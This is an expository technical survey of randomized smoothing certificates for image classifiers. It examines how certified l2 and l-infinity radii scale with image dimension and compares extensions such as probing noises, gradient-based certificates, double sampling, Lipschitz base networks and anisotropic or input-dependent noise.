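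The cotype theorem covers classifiers with two classes, and Yang and colleagues do not know whether an equally strong limit holds for more. Having more classes does not help current certificates avoid the limit, because they consider only the two most likely classes and bound separately how much the probability of each can change. The proof would not cover a method that used the joint behaviour of many classes.

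## Can the noise simply grow with the dimension?

The noise can grow with the dimension d when the added dimensions only show the same image at a higher resolution. The l-infinity radius of a Gaussian certificate is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √d, so it stays the same if σ grows in proportion to √d and p_A does not fall. But p_A does fall if the classifier relies on fine detail. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy drops long before σ has grown in proportion to √d.

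### Averaging neighbouring pixels

Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 and at 224 pixels a side, both with Gaussian noise of level 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the large version but hard in the small one. Neighbouring pixels in the large version show nearly the same thing, so averaging them removes much of the noise while preserving most of the image.

They turn this observation into a proof. Suppose a smoothed classifier for small pictures uses the base classifier f′ and the noise level σ′. To classify pictures twice as wide and twice as high, we build a new base classifier that averages every block of 2 by 2 pixels and passes the result to f′. We then smooth it with twice the noise, 2σ′. The average of four independent draws has a standard deviation of

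2σ′ / √4 = σ′

so f′ receives exactly the noisy small pictures it received before. All class probabilities stay the same, including p_A. Because σ has doubled, the certified l2 radius doubles too.

Doubling the width and height multiplies d by 4 and √d by 2, which cancels the gain for l-infinity. In general, making a picture m times as wide and high multiplies the l_p radius by m^(2/p) for p of at least 2. For m = 2 the radius changes by these factors:

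| Norm | σ and p_A both unchanged | σ doubled, p_A unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 1 | 2 |
| l3 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| l4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| l8 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| l-infinity | 0.5 | 1 |

The proof holds for any base classifier, so it also applies to ImageNet. Shrinking a picture from 224 to 32 pixels a side averages each 7 by 7 block of pixels into one, which reduces the noise level sevenfold. A smoothed classifier with noise level 3.2 on full-size pictures can therefore certify as many of them at radius 8/255 as one with noise level 0.46 can on the 32-pixel versions.

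So higher resolution never has to reduce the l-infinity radius, but this construction doesn't benefit from it either. The classifier has to distinguish a thousand classes using tiny, noisy images. Shrinking each image before adding the noise would work just as well, and that is a simple case of smoothing in fewer dimensions.

### A test on enlarged pictures

Blum and colleagues tested the scaling by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 48 and 64. They raised σ in proportion to √d, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and increased the size of the l2 attacks used in training by the same factors. After they converted the certified radii to l-infinity, the three certified-accuracy curves were similar. All three share a sampling ceiling of about 2.1 intensity levels out of 255, because σ/√d is the same for each.

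They read this as support for their theorem, which requires the noise to grow with √d. However, the experiment used only Gaussian noise, and for a given p_A the Gaussian radius is proportional to σ/√d by definition. The experiment tested whether p_A would hold up under the larger noise, and it did. The result therefore supports the resolution argument at least as much as the theorem.

The test differs from switching to more detailed photographs because enlarging a picture adds no information. A CIFAR-10 picture enlarged to 64 pixels a side has 12,288 values, but contains only the information in the original 3,072. Every difference between two enlarged pictures extends over several neighbouring pixels, so averaging those pixels can recover it from the noise.

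### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so at equal σ and p_A, their certified l-infinity radius is 7 times smaller.

The tables of Cohen and colleagues suggest a milder loss. At σ = 0.5, the median l2 radius among correctly classified pictures was about 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, which converts to l-infinity radii of 3.3 and 1.0 intensity levels. At σ = 1, the medians convert to about 4.3 and 1.2 levels. The loss is a factor of about 3.5, because the higher p_A on ImageNet offset roughly half of the full factor.

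To offset all of it, ImageNet classifiers would have to tolerate seven times as much noise. Cohen and colleagues' figures for ordinary accuracy show how far they are from this. The last column gives the noise that would remain in each value if one averaged an ImageNet picture down to 32 pixels a side:

| σ | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet noise after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
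| 0.25 | 77% | 67% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 57% | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 47% | 44% | 0.14 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy by a third, not much less than the CIFAR-10 network lost over the same range. If the ImageNet network needed only the detail in a 32-pixel picture, σ = 1 should hardly have affected it, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still 83% at a noise level of 0.12.

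The comparison shows that the √d rule fails for a realistic change from small images to large ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of d. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, some of which differ only in small features, and the two networks had different architectures.

### Which details the noise destroys

Suppose two pictures differ only in a square patch, where every value differs by c. If the patch spans a fraction s of the picture's width and height, it contains s²d values, and the Euclidean distance between the pictures is c · s · √d. Enlarging the pictures increases d but leaves c and s unchanged, so if σ grows as √d, the distance stays the same number of standard deviations and the patch remains as visible as before.

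A patch with a fixed number of pixels, by contrast, keeps the same Euclidean length as the picture grows around it, while the noise rises. For example, if two ImageNet bird pictures differ only in a 6 by 6 pixel mark that distinguishes their species, with a contrast of 0.5 in all three colours, they are 5.2 apart in Euclidean distance. The best possible classifier can tell them apart almost without error at σ = 0.5. A Gaussian certificate for 8/255 at p_A = 0.99 needs σ = 5.2, and at that noise level the same classifier is right only 69% of the time.

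The certificate itself also rules this distinction out. It requires an l2 radius of 12.2 around each picture, and two pictures with different labels cannot both have that radius unless they are at least 24.4 apart. For a patch, this requirement becomes

c · s · √d ≥ 2 · r · √d, and therefore s ≥ 2r / c

where r is the l-infinity radius. The dimension cancels. At 8/255 and a contrast of 0.5, the patch must cover at least an eighth of the picture's width and height, which is 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 28 on ImageNet. Adding pixels does not let the classifier use any smaller features.

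This restriction comes from certifying an l2 ball large enough to contain the whole cube, not from the l-infinity threat model itself. In the l-infinity norm, the two birds are about 127 intensity levels apart, so a classifier could in principle distinguish them and still withstand any change of up to 8 levels per pixel.

### What large noise does to a classifier

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so we can't raise the contrast along with the noise. Coarse differences can still remain detectable, because the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture grows as √d, as fast as the noise.

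In the ImageNet results above, accuracy falls by 10 points when σ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and by 13 more when σ rises to 1. If each of the next two doublings lowered it by another 13 points, accuracy would be about 18% at σ = 4, which is within the range of σ needed for a radius of 8/255, and certified accuracy would be even lower. This extrapolation is rough and applies to the networks of 2019. Better training or denoising would improve the accuracy.

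Smoothing also changes the shape of each class's region. A half-space keeps its boundary under symmetric noise, but a region enclosed from several sides shrinks. If the base classifier returns class A only on a slab that extends w to either side of its centre, the smoothed classifier returns A somewhere only if

2 · Φ(w/σ) − 1 > 1/2, which means w > 0.67σ

A thinner slab disappears altogether. Corners retreat as well. If k perpendicular planes bound the region of class A, a picture equally far from all of them keeps its label only at a distance t with Φ(t/σ)^k above one half:

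| Number of planes | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance needed from each plane | 0 | 0.55σ | 1.5σ | 2.5σ |

These distances are only enough for the picture to keep its label, with a certified radius of zero. Class regions enclosed by others shrink the most, so a moderate fall in average accuracy can hide a severe fall for particular classes.

Training with noise teaches the base classifier to recognise noisy copies, but it can remove small regions too. In a one-dimensional example, a picture of class B lies at 0 and pictures of class A at −1 and 1. A classifier trained on noisy copies learns to return, at each point, the class whose copies are more common there. At 0, copies of class B are the more common only if

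1 > 2 · exp(−1 / 2σ²)

which holds for σ below 0.85. With more noise, the trained classifier returns A everywhere, even for the clean picture of class B. The smoothed classifier gets that picture wrong already from σ = 0.66, because the region of class B has become too narrow to win the vote.

In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this kind. For a given training set and noise distribution, they identify a noise threshold above which a classifier trained on noisy copies may be unable to fit all the training labels, even if the same kind of classifier could fit them without noise. When that happens, some ways of labelling the pictures become impossible, but the smaller set of possible classifiers also makes overfitting less likely.

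The experiments included pictures with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. More noise brought training accuracy closer to test accuracy, but it considerably lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures. Training with noise also gave some resistance to attacks even without the vote.

Whether noisy training helps depends on the data. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) proves that, with two classes, noisy training cannot be expected to help without stronger assumptions about the data distribution, and describes distributions for which it does help. In practice, the training noise has to rise with the smoothing noise. When Cohen and colleagues smoothed with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy fell if they trained at any other noise level, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

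### Does the l2 radius shrink as well?

The l2 certificate for Gaussian noise contains no d, yet Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, report a curse of dimensionality for l2 itself. Their theorem covers every continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin, whether or not its values are independent. Let ρ be the radius of the ball, centred on the origin, that contains a share p_A / (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷) of the noise. Then the certified l2 radius is less than

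5ρ / √d

The proof again constructs a classifier that an attack defeats. The classifier returns A on the ball of radius ρ around the clean picture, except for a cap cut off by a plane at distance 5ρ/√d from the centre. It returns B on the cap and everywhere outside the ball.

For a point at distance ρ from the centre, the component in a random direction has a standard deviation of ρ/√d, so the cap begins five standard deviations from the centre. Averaged over all directions, the cap contains less than one part in two million of the noise in the ball. In at least one direction, it must contain no more than this average, even if the noise is not spherical. Cutting off that cap leaves A with the required probability.

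The attacker now moves the picture straight to the cutting plane. By symmetry, at most half of the noise falls on the side where the classifier can return A, so A no longer has a majority. The attack has length 5ρ/√d, and no certificate based on p_A alone can exceed this length.

For Gaussian noise, nearly all noise vectors lie in a thin shell at distance σ√d, so ρ is close to σ√d and the bound is about 5σ, independent of d. This is consistent with the usual certificate, which gives 2.3σ at p_A = 0.99 and 3.1σ at 0.999. Once p_A reaches 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷, no finite ball contains the required share of the noise, so the bound no longer applies. The Gaussian certificate is then 4.9σ.

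Whether the l2 radius shrinks therefore depends on what stays fixed as d grows. These are the values for Gaussian noise at p_A = 0.999:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| **Same noise per value** | | |
| σ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical length of the noise | 27.7 | 194 |
| Certified l2 radius | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Upper bound of Wu and colleagues | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| **Same total length** | | |
| σ | 0.5 | 0.07 |
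| Typical length of the noise | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Certified l2 radius | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Upper bound of Wu and colleagues | 2.6 | 0.36 |

Wu and colleagues take the second view in one comparison, setting σ to 1/√d so that the noise has a typical length of 1 whatever the dimension. This is the natural choice for inputs whose Euclidean length stays fixed, such as lists of features scaled to length 1. But the length of a picture grows with √d if its brightness stays the same. Fixing the total noise would then unnecessarily reduce the noise added to each pixel as d grows. The first half of the table therefore applies to pictures, and it shows no loss in l2.

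Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that certifying the same l2 radius is less impressive on a picture 224 pixels a side than on one 56 pixels a side. Dividing the radius by √d gives the root mean square change per value, which for a radius of 1.5 is about 7 intensity levels on CIFAR-10 and 1 on ImageNet. The same division converts an l2 certificate to l-infinity, so relative to the size of the picture, the l2 guarantee shrinks as fast as the l-infinity one unless σ grows.

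The theorem also limits the l2 radius that other noise distributions can certify. If the noise has independent coordinates whose tails are not too heavy, its length again concentrates near σ√d, and it cannot certify a radius much larger than 5σ at ordinary values of p_A. At p_A = 0.99, such noise could at most roughly double the Gaussian radius.

A second bound replaces ρ with a radius that also depends on the individual picture. Wu and colleagues calculated this bound for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, using a network trained with noise. They report that certified radii are close to their upper bounds on real data.

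For noise with spherical symmetry, the attacker can choose any direction, including the one that changes every value equally. The l2 bound then converts directly to an l_p bound for p above 2:

certified l_p radius < 5ρ / d^(1 − 1/p)

When ρ is near σ√d, this bound is about 5σ · d^(1/p − 1/2), with the same dependence on d as before. On ImageNet with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the l-infinity bound is 1.6 intensity levels, about twice the certified radius of 0.76.

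The bound holds for spherical noise at nearly any p_A. Neither Kumar and colleagues' bound for independent noise nor Yang and colleagues' cotype theorem covers this case. The bound also holds for noise with infinite variance, because ρ depends on where most of the noise lies, not on its average squared length. Like the other limits, it applies only to certificates computed from class probabilities under a single noise distribution.

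## Would more information about the classifier give larger certificates?

More information about the classifier can give larger certificates and, in principle, remove the factor √d. The theorems that limit l-infinity radii apply only to certificates computed from class probabilities under the smoothing noise. In experiments, extra measurements have added only a few percentage points of certified accuracy, because the measurements that would help most need far too many samples in thousands of dimensions.

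### Probing the classifier with other noises

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) uses separate noise distributions for two tasks that normally share one. The voting noise defines the smoothed classifier and determines its accuracy. Probing noises are used only to gather information about the base classifier during certification, so they can have any size or shape without making predictions worse.

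An example shows what the standard certificate misses. Suppose the voting noise is uniform in an l2 ball of radius r. The base classifier returns class B inside a cone whose tip is the clean picture, and class A everywhere else. The most damaging attack moves the picture along the axis of the cone, and the ball of noisy copies moves with it. The standard certificate knows only what share of the original ball belongs to A. It must assume that class B fills the part of the shifted ball that lies outside the original one, so it can count votes for A only where the two balls overlap. For an attack of length r/10, the overlap is:

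| Dimension d | 10 | 100 | 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 150,528 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ball that overlaps | 87% | 62% | 0.6% | practically 0 |

In 3,072 dimensions, a cone whose side makes a 60-degree angle with its axis contains almost none of the shifted ball. Class A therefore keeps nearly every vote, but the standard certificate can guarantee at most 0.6% of them. The gap shrinks as the cone widens and disappears at about 87 degrees, where the boundary is almost flat.

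An l-infinity attack that changes every value by a tenth of σ has this length, because r is about σ√d. For an l2 attack of length σ, the overlap stays near 62% in any high dimension. The overlap in the table therefore collapses for the same reason that l-infinity guarantees shrink as dimension grows.

To combine several probing noises, Ettedgui and colleagues use a generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma from 1952. If the probing noises have densities q₁ to qₙ, the least robust classifier returns A where

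density of the shifted voting noise ≤ k₁·q₁ + k₂·q₂ + … + kₙ·qₙ

The weights k must give this classifier the measured probability of A under every probing noise. Each additional noise rules out some classifiers, so if the probabilities are exact, the certificate can grow but cannot shrink.

The standard certificate seems to underestimate the robustness of real classifiers. If a certified radius is already as large as possible, the probability of A must fall when the ball of noise grows slightly. Ettedgui and colleagues increased the noise size by 0.05 for three CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues had trained with uniform noise of size 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The probability of the correct class rose for nearly half of the correctly classified pictures. The test doesn't measure how large the underestimate is.

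They also prove that enough probing noises can approximate the exact guarantee as closely as desired. The proof divides the input space into small cubes and probes each cube with its own uniform noise, so the number of noises grows exponentially with d. Even two cubes along each axis would require about 10^925 noises on CIFAR-10.

Prior knowledge of the decision boundary can greatly reduce this number. If the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at the picture, two balls of different sizes are enough to determine its angle. Ettedgui and colleagues hope that a few such balls could also map the piecewise flat boundaries of ReLU networks. They did not build a working certificate, because finding the weights k is itself a hard optimisation problem.

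### Class scores and gradients

One version of the f-divergence framework of Dvijotham and colleagues uses the full distribution of the classifier's outputs under noise, not just the probability of the winning class. *CRFL* (2021), which applies the framework to noise in a model's parameters, notes that convex optimisation solves the resulting problem efficiently. But Ettedgui and colleagues describe the resulting certificates as only slightly better than earlier ones. The method uses the classifier's outputs on noisy copies of the input, but not the locations of those copies. With Gaussian noise, its divergences also depend only on the Euclidean length of the attack, so converting to l-infinity still divides the certified radius by √d.

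The gradient of the smoothed probability does contain information about location. It shows in which direction the probability of class A rises fastest, and it can be estimated from labels alone:

gradient = average of (noise vector if the copy receives class A, otherwise zero) / σ²

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) independently derived the same l2 certificate from p_A and the length of this gradient. For a given p_A, the gradient is longest when the boundary is flat. A shorter gradient rules out the half-space, and the worst case becomes a slab of class A between two parallel planes, with errors on both sides.

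A gradient of zero helps the l2 certificate most. The errors on the two sides then balance, and solving for the attack that reduces A to half the votes gives these radii, in multiples of σ:

| p_A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard radius | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Radius if the gradient is zero | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 1.64 | 2.58 |

The gain is large only when the vote is close. The gradient can be zero even if the errors lie in just two opposite regions, because their effects cancel. Levine and colleagues call this a negative result because their certificate is tight, so no other proof can give a larger certificate from the same two numbers.

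For l-infinity, a zero gradient leaves the factor √d in place, because the slab can face a corner of the cube. A gradient of the greatest possible length would help much more, because it would prove that the boundary is flat and its direction would show which pixels matter. If only one pixel value matters, the l-infinity radius equals the l2 radius.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier at one point determine it everywhere. Knowing all these derivatives would therefore give the exact safe region in every norm, as long as p_A is above one half. The impossibility theorems do not cover certificates of this kind. But for a CIFAR-10 image, there are 4.7 million distinct second derivatives alone.

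Even measuring the first derivatives is impractical. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement of the whole gradient takes 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet image. Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 images a second, so 10 billion copies would take it about 140 days.

Estimating the gradient's length takes fewer samples, and their number grows as √d. But the l-infinity certificate needs the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and the number of samples needed to estimate that sum grows in proportion to d. Mohapatra and colleagues used 4 million copies per CIFAR-10 picture to obtain a small l-infinity improvement over the standard certificate. Otherwise they still divided the l2 radius by √d. Their l1 gains were larger but still fell short of what uniform noise achieves.

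Levine and colleagues' own estimator needed at least 10 million noisy copies to give significant gains on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They therefore proposed dipole smoothing, a measurement that needs fewer samples. It classifies noisy copies in opposite pairs, x + ε and x − ε. If both copies in a pair are misclassified, an attack in a single direction cannot move towards both. The number of samples needed does not depend explicitly on the dimension d.

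At σ = 0.25, dipole smoothing gave modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially with a million copies per picture. It mostly helped pictures with small radii. Large radii sometimes shrank slightly, because two estimates now had to be made from a fixed number of copies.

### Double sampling

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures the probability of the correct class under two noise distributions. The first, the voting noise, multiplies the Gaussian density by a negative power of the noise's length, as Zhang and colleagues had done, but the power is so large that the noise no longer lies in a thin shell. In the paper's ImageNet setting, the standard deviation of the noise's squared length is half its mean, compared with 0.4% of the mean for Gaussian noise. The second distribution is the first cut off at a length T, so sampling from it measures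 how often the classifier is right when the noise is short.

Certification then works as follows:

1. Draw 50,000 copies with each noise and compute a confidence interval for the probability of the correct class under each.
2. Propose a radius and choose the least favourable pair of probabilities within the two intervals.
3. Among all classifiers with these two probabilities, find the one that gives the correct class the fewest votes after an attack of that length.
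4. If it still has more than half, try a larger radius, and otherwise a smaller one.

The third step is a minimisation with two constraints. Li and colleagues give each constraint a multiplier and solve the dual problem, which they prove has the same optimum. The worst classifier again depends on the ratio of the shifted density to the original, but it uses one cut-off for noise shorter than T and another for longer noise, which two binary searches find. The calculation takes about three seconds for an ImageNet picture, while sampling takes about 200 seconds.

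Double sampling can certify an l2 radius that grows as √d if the classifier has what Li and colleagues call the concentration property. In the simplest case, the classifier must correctly classify practically every noisy copy whose noise is shorter than the median length of Gaussian noise, which is close to σ√d.

After an attack of length R, a copy whose noise has length s lies about √(s² + R²) from the clean picture, because the noise is nearly perpendicular to the attack. It is still inside the safe ball if

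s² + R² < dσ²

The prediction survives if this holds for more than half of the copies. The voting noise has an average squared length of dσ², but some very long vectors raise that average, so the median is lower. In the ImageNet setting it is about 8% lower, which leaves room for an R of roughly 0.29 · σ√d. For Gaussian noise the median and the average nearly coincide, and the room for R does not grow with d. The formal theorem covers a range of settings and guarantees a more cautious radius:

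R ≥ 0.02 · σ√d, for sufficiently large d

Dividing by √d gives an l-infinity radius of 0.02σ, which does not depend on the dimension. At σ = 0.5, this would be 2.6 intensity levels out of 255 for pictures of any size, compared with 0.76 levels for the Gaussian certificate on ImageNet at p_A = 0.99.

The measured gains are much smaller than this comparison suggests. With networks trained to give consistent predictions on different noisy copies, Li and colleagues found these certified accuracies:

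| Images and certificate | l2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 50.9% | 32.3% | 13.8% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10, double sampling | 52.5% | 35.2% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| ImageNet, standard | 49.8% | 36.8% | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, double sampling | 52.4% | 39.3% | 22.6% | 10.4% |

At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, SmoothAdv reached 20% certified accuracy with ordinary Gaussian noise and the standard certificate, about twice the result for double sampling. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the best training methods with Gaussian noise do as well as theirs or slightly better.

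In one ImageNet test, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius. However, the network had been trained with Gaussian noise but smoothed with the new noise, and this mismatch put the standard certificate at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues suggest that training designed for double sampling might do better.

*[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reproduced the CIFAR-10 experiments and mostly obtained similar results. For a network trained with ordinary noise augmentation at σ = 0.5, it reports a certified accuracy of 20.2% at radius 1.0. The original paper reports 20.3% for double sampling and 17.1% for the standard certificate. Some of the reproduction's other results were lower than the original paper's results for the standard certificate, for example 60.5% against 63.9% at radius 0.25 with another training method.

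### Do real classifiers meet the assumption?

The concentration property requires the base classifier to be right almost everywhere within a distance of about σ√d, which is 50 times the radius that the theorem certifies.

If two pictures with different labels both have such a ball around them, they must be at least 2σ√d apart. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no two pictures are more than √d apart. The property therefore cannot hold exactly for pictures of two different classes when σ is above 0.5. At σ = 0.25, the pixel values of the two pictures would have to differ by a root mean square of at least 0.5, half the range from black to white.

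Experiments with random noise cannot detect this conflict. Li and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on 100 pictures. For a significant portion of them, the network was nearly always right until the noise reached a length of about σ√d. But with so many dimensions, noisy copies of a picture almost never land in the region where the balls around two pictures overlap.

On ImageNet, the theorem's radius of 0.02 · σ√d equals 7.8σ. Certifying that radius from samples would require ruling out a flat boundary at that distance, which would cause fewer than one error in 200 trillion copies inside the ball. In Li and colleagues' simulations, sampling error quickly suppressed the radius's growth with √d, although double sampling still certified larger radii than the standard method.

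Shu and colleagues tested the assumption indirectly by changing how fast the density of the voting noise falls with its length. They replaced the square in the exponential with a general exponent η. If the concentration property holds, theory predicts larger radii for smaller η in nearly all settings. On real classifiers the opposite happened. These are certified accuracies on ImageNet, all with double sampling:

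| Voting noise | l2 radius 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 26.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| η = 1 | 32.8% | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| η = 2 (Li and colleagues) | 35.2% | 18.8% | 6.1% |
| η = 8 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary Gaussian noise | 38.0% | 21.5% | 11.4% |

The largest gain from changing η was 6.4 percentage points, from 2.2% to 8.6% at radius 3.25. Shu and colleagues attribute the reversal to real classifiers not fully having the concentration property. Double sampling also gained less over the standard certificate as η rose, and they expect ordinary Gaussian noise to be the upper limit. This complicates the original argument, because the proof of growth with √d does not work for Gaussian noise.

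In their review of smoothing methods, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) similarly say that gradients and other local information add heavy computation for limited gains. They also criticize double sampling for its extra computation, though Li and colleagues measured this as small compared with the computation needed for sampling.

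### Networks that cannot change abruptly

Another kind of information comes from how a network is built. A network is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L per unit of distance. The standard smoothing certificate needs no such limit on the base classifier because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, the Gaussian noise itself limits how fast the smoothed probabilities can change.

Only a classifier that jumps from one class to another at a flat boundary reaches the limit. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) points out that a Lipschitz classifier cannot jump, so its smoothed version changes more slowly and has a larger certified radius. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) likewise builds its smoothed classifier from a Lipschitz network.

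For a class score between 0 and 1, the steepest possible boundary is a ramp of width 1/L. After smoothing, its slope is at most

L · (2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1)

instead of 0.40/σ for a jump. At σ = 0.5 and for an average score just above one half, this increases the radius as follows:

| L | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in radius | 1% | 17% | 67% |

At L = 4, the ramp is narrow compared with the noise, so smoothing blurs it almost as much as it would blur a jump. At L = 0.5, the noise is hardly necessary, since an unsmoothed score of 0.9 already guarantees an l2 radius of 0.8, compared with 0.64 for ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 at p_A = 0.9.

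*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives radii that can also use a limit valid only near the input, which may be much smaller than the network-wide limit. In a simulation with a 4-Lipschitz classifier, the standard certificate underestimates the radius, but the example is meant only to illustrate the possible gains.

Using such a limit gives up the main attraction of smoothing, that it works with any network. Levine and colleagues rejected Lipschitz-constrained networks for this reason when looking for ways to estimate gradients.

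Bounding how fast the classifier's output can change with Euclidean distance also leaves the factor √d in the l-infinity radius. A bound in terms of l-infinity distance would remove this factor, because averaging over noisy copies of the input preserves the bound. But l-infinity distance networks such as SortNet already have such a bound, and they certify images without noise.

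## Does it help to change the noise by direction or by input, or to smooth in fewer dimensions?

Changing the noise by direction or by input can enlarge certificates, but the factor √d stays in the l-infinity radius. Smoothing in fewer dimensions can reduce how much the guarantee shrinks if the classifier can work from only a small part of the image, or if the attacker can change only a few values.

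### Noise that varies by direction

Ordinary smoothing adds equally strong noise to every value. Anisotropic smoothing gives each value i its own noise level σ_i, for instance more noise in the background than on the object. Its guarantee follows from a change of units. If we divide each value by its σ_i, the noise becomes ordinary Gaussian noise of level 1, and a change δ_i becomes δ_i/σ_i. The usual theorem then applies, and the prediction is safe as long as

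(δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)²

These changes fill the ellipsoid mentioned earlier. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) searches for a large ellipsoid around each picture separately. It starts from the best single noise level for the picture and takes 100 optimisation steps, each using 100 noisy copies. The optimisation favours a larger volume, and also a longer shortest axis because that axis sets the size of the largest l2 ball inside the ellipsoid.

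They measure volume by a proxy radius, which is Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the geometric mean of the noise levels. The l-infinity radius depends on a different average. An attacker who changes every value by r reaches the edge of the ellipsoid at

r = Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_d²)

The smallest noise levels dominate this sum, whereas large ones can raise the volume without limit. At equal p_A, the three measures compare as follows, relative to a noise level of 0.5 everywhere:

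| Noise levels | l2 ball | Proxy radius | l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 on half the values, 1 on the rest | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 on half the values, 2 on the rest | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.70 |

On a CIFAR-10 image, the ellipsoid in the last row has about 10^462 times the volume of the ball in the first row, yet its l-infinity radius is 30% smaller. For a given p_A and average variance, equal noise on all values gives the largest l-infinity radius. Uneven noise can therefore help only if the classifier recognises images better under it.

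In the experiments it did. With networks trained by Cohen and colleagues' method, certified accuracy was:

| Noise | CIFAR-10, l2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | ImageNet, l2 radius 1.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level for all pictures | 51% | 27% | 41% | 12% |
| One level per picture | 62% | 39% | 46% | 15% |
| ANCER | 77% | 53% | 62% | 29% |

Eiras and colleagues traced the gain over a single noise level per picture to p_A. The smallest noise level within a picture was about as large as the single level had been, but the noise followed the shape of the decision boundary better, which raised p_A.

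They report no l-infinity radii, but the l-infinity radius must lie between the l2 radius and the proxy radius, each divided by √d. The average on CIFAR-10 is therefore between 6.7 and 8.2 intensity levels out of 255, compared with 3.3 for a fixed noise level. On ImageNet it is between 1.2 and 1.3, compared with 0.7. The radius roughly doubles on both datasets, but it is still much smaller for large pictures than for small ones. Both adaptive methods in the table choose the noise after seeing the picture, which the usual proof does not cover.

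### Why the noise level cannot simply follow the picture

The best σ differs from picture to picture, which makes it attractive to adapt σ to the input. A picture near a decision boundary needs little noise, while one far from any boundary could have a larger radius with more noise. But an attacker who changes the input may also change the σ chosen for it. The proof for Gaussian noise does not cover this case, because it assumes that the noise has the same distribution around the clean picture and the altered one.

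Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that when the original and altered pictures get different noise levels, the squared terms in the density ratio no longer cancel, so the flat boundary of the least robust classifier becomes a sphere. The wrong class fills the inside of the sphere if the altered picture gets less noise, and the outside if it gets more.

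Such a classifier is very effective because high-dimensional noise concentrates in a thin shell. On CIFAR-10, noise has a typical length of 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 at σ = 0.45, each with a spread of only about 0.3. Suppose the base classifier returns class A when a noisy copy lies more than 26.3 from the clean picture, and class B otherwise. At σ = 0.5, class A gets more than 99.99% of the votes. If an attacker can lower the rule's σ to 0.45 by changing the picture very slightly, the change in σ makes class B win by a similar margin.

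Súkeník and colleagues proved that no certificate from p_A alone can cover an altered picture whose noise level is lower than the original's by more than about

√( ln(1/(1 − p_A)) / d )

as a share of the original level. Their exact limits, with ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 pixels, are:

| Largest permitted drop in σ | p_A = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.4% | 7.6% | 9.2% |
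| CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

These limits apply even when the two pictures are practically identical. The noise level σ must vary even less for the certificate to cover a useful distance as well. A similar limit applies to increases in σ.

The noise level σ can differ more between unrelated pictures because they lie far apart. Distances between pictures grow as √d, but the average σ has to grow as √d too, and a larger σ tightens the restriction on how much it can change. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that, for a smoothly varying rule, the relative difference in σ between two random test pictures has to shrink as 1/√d.

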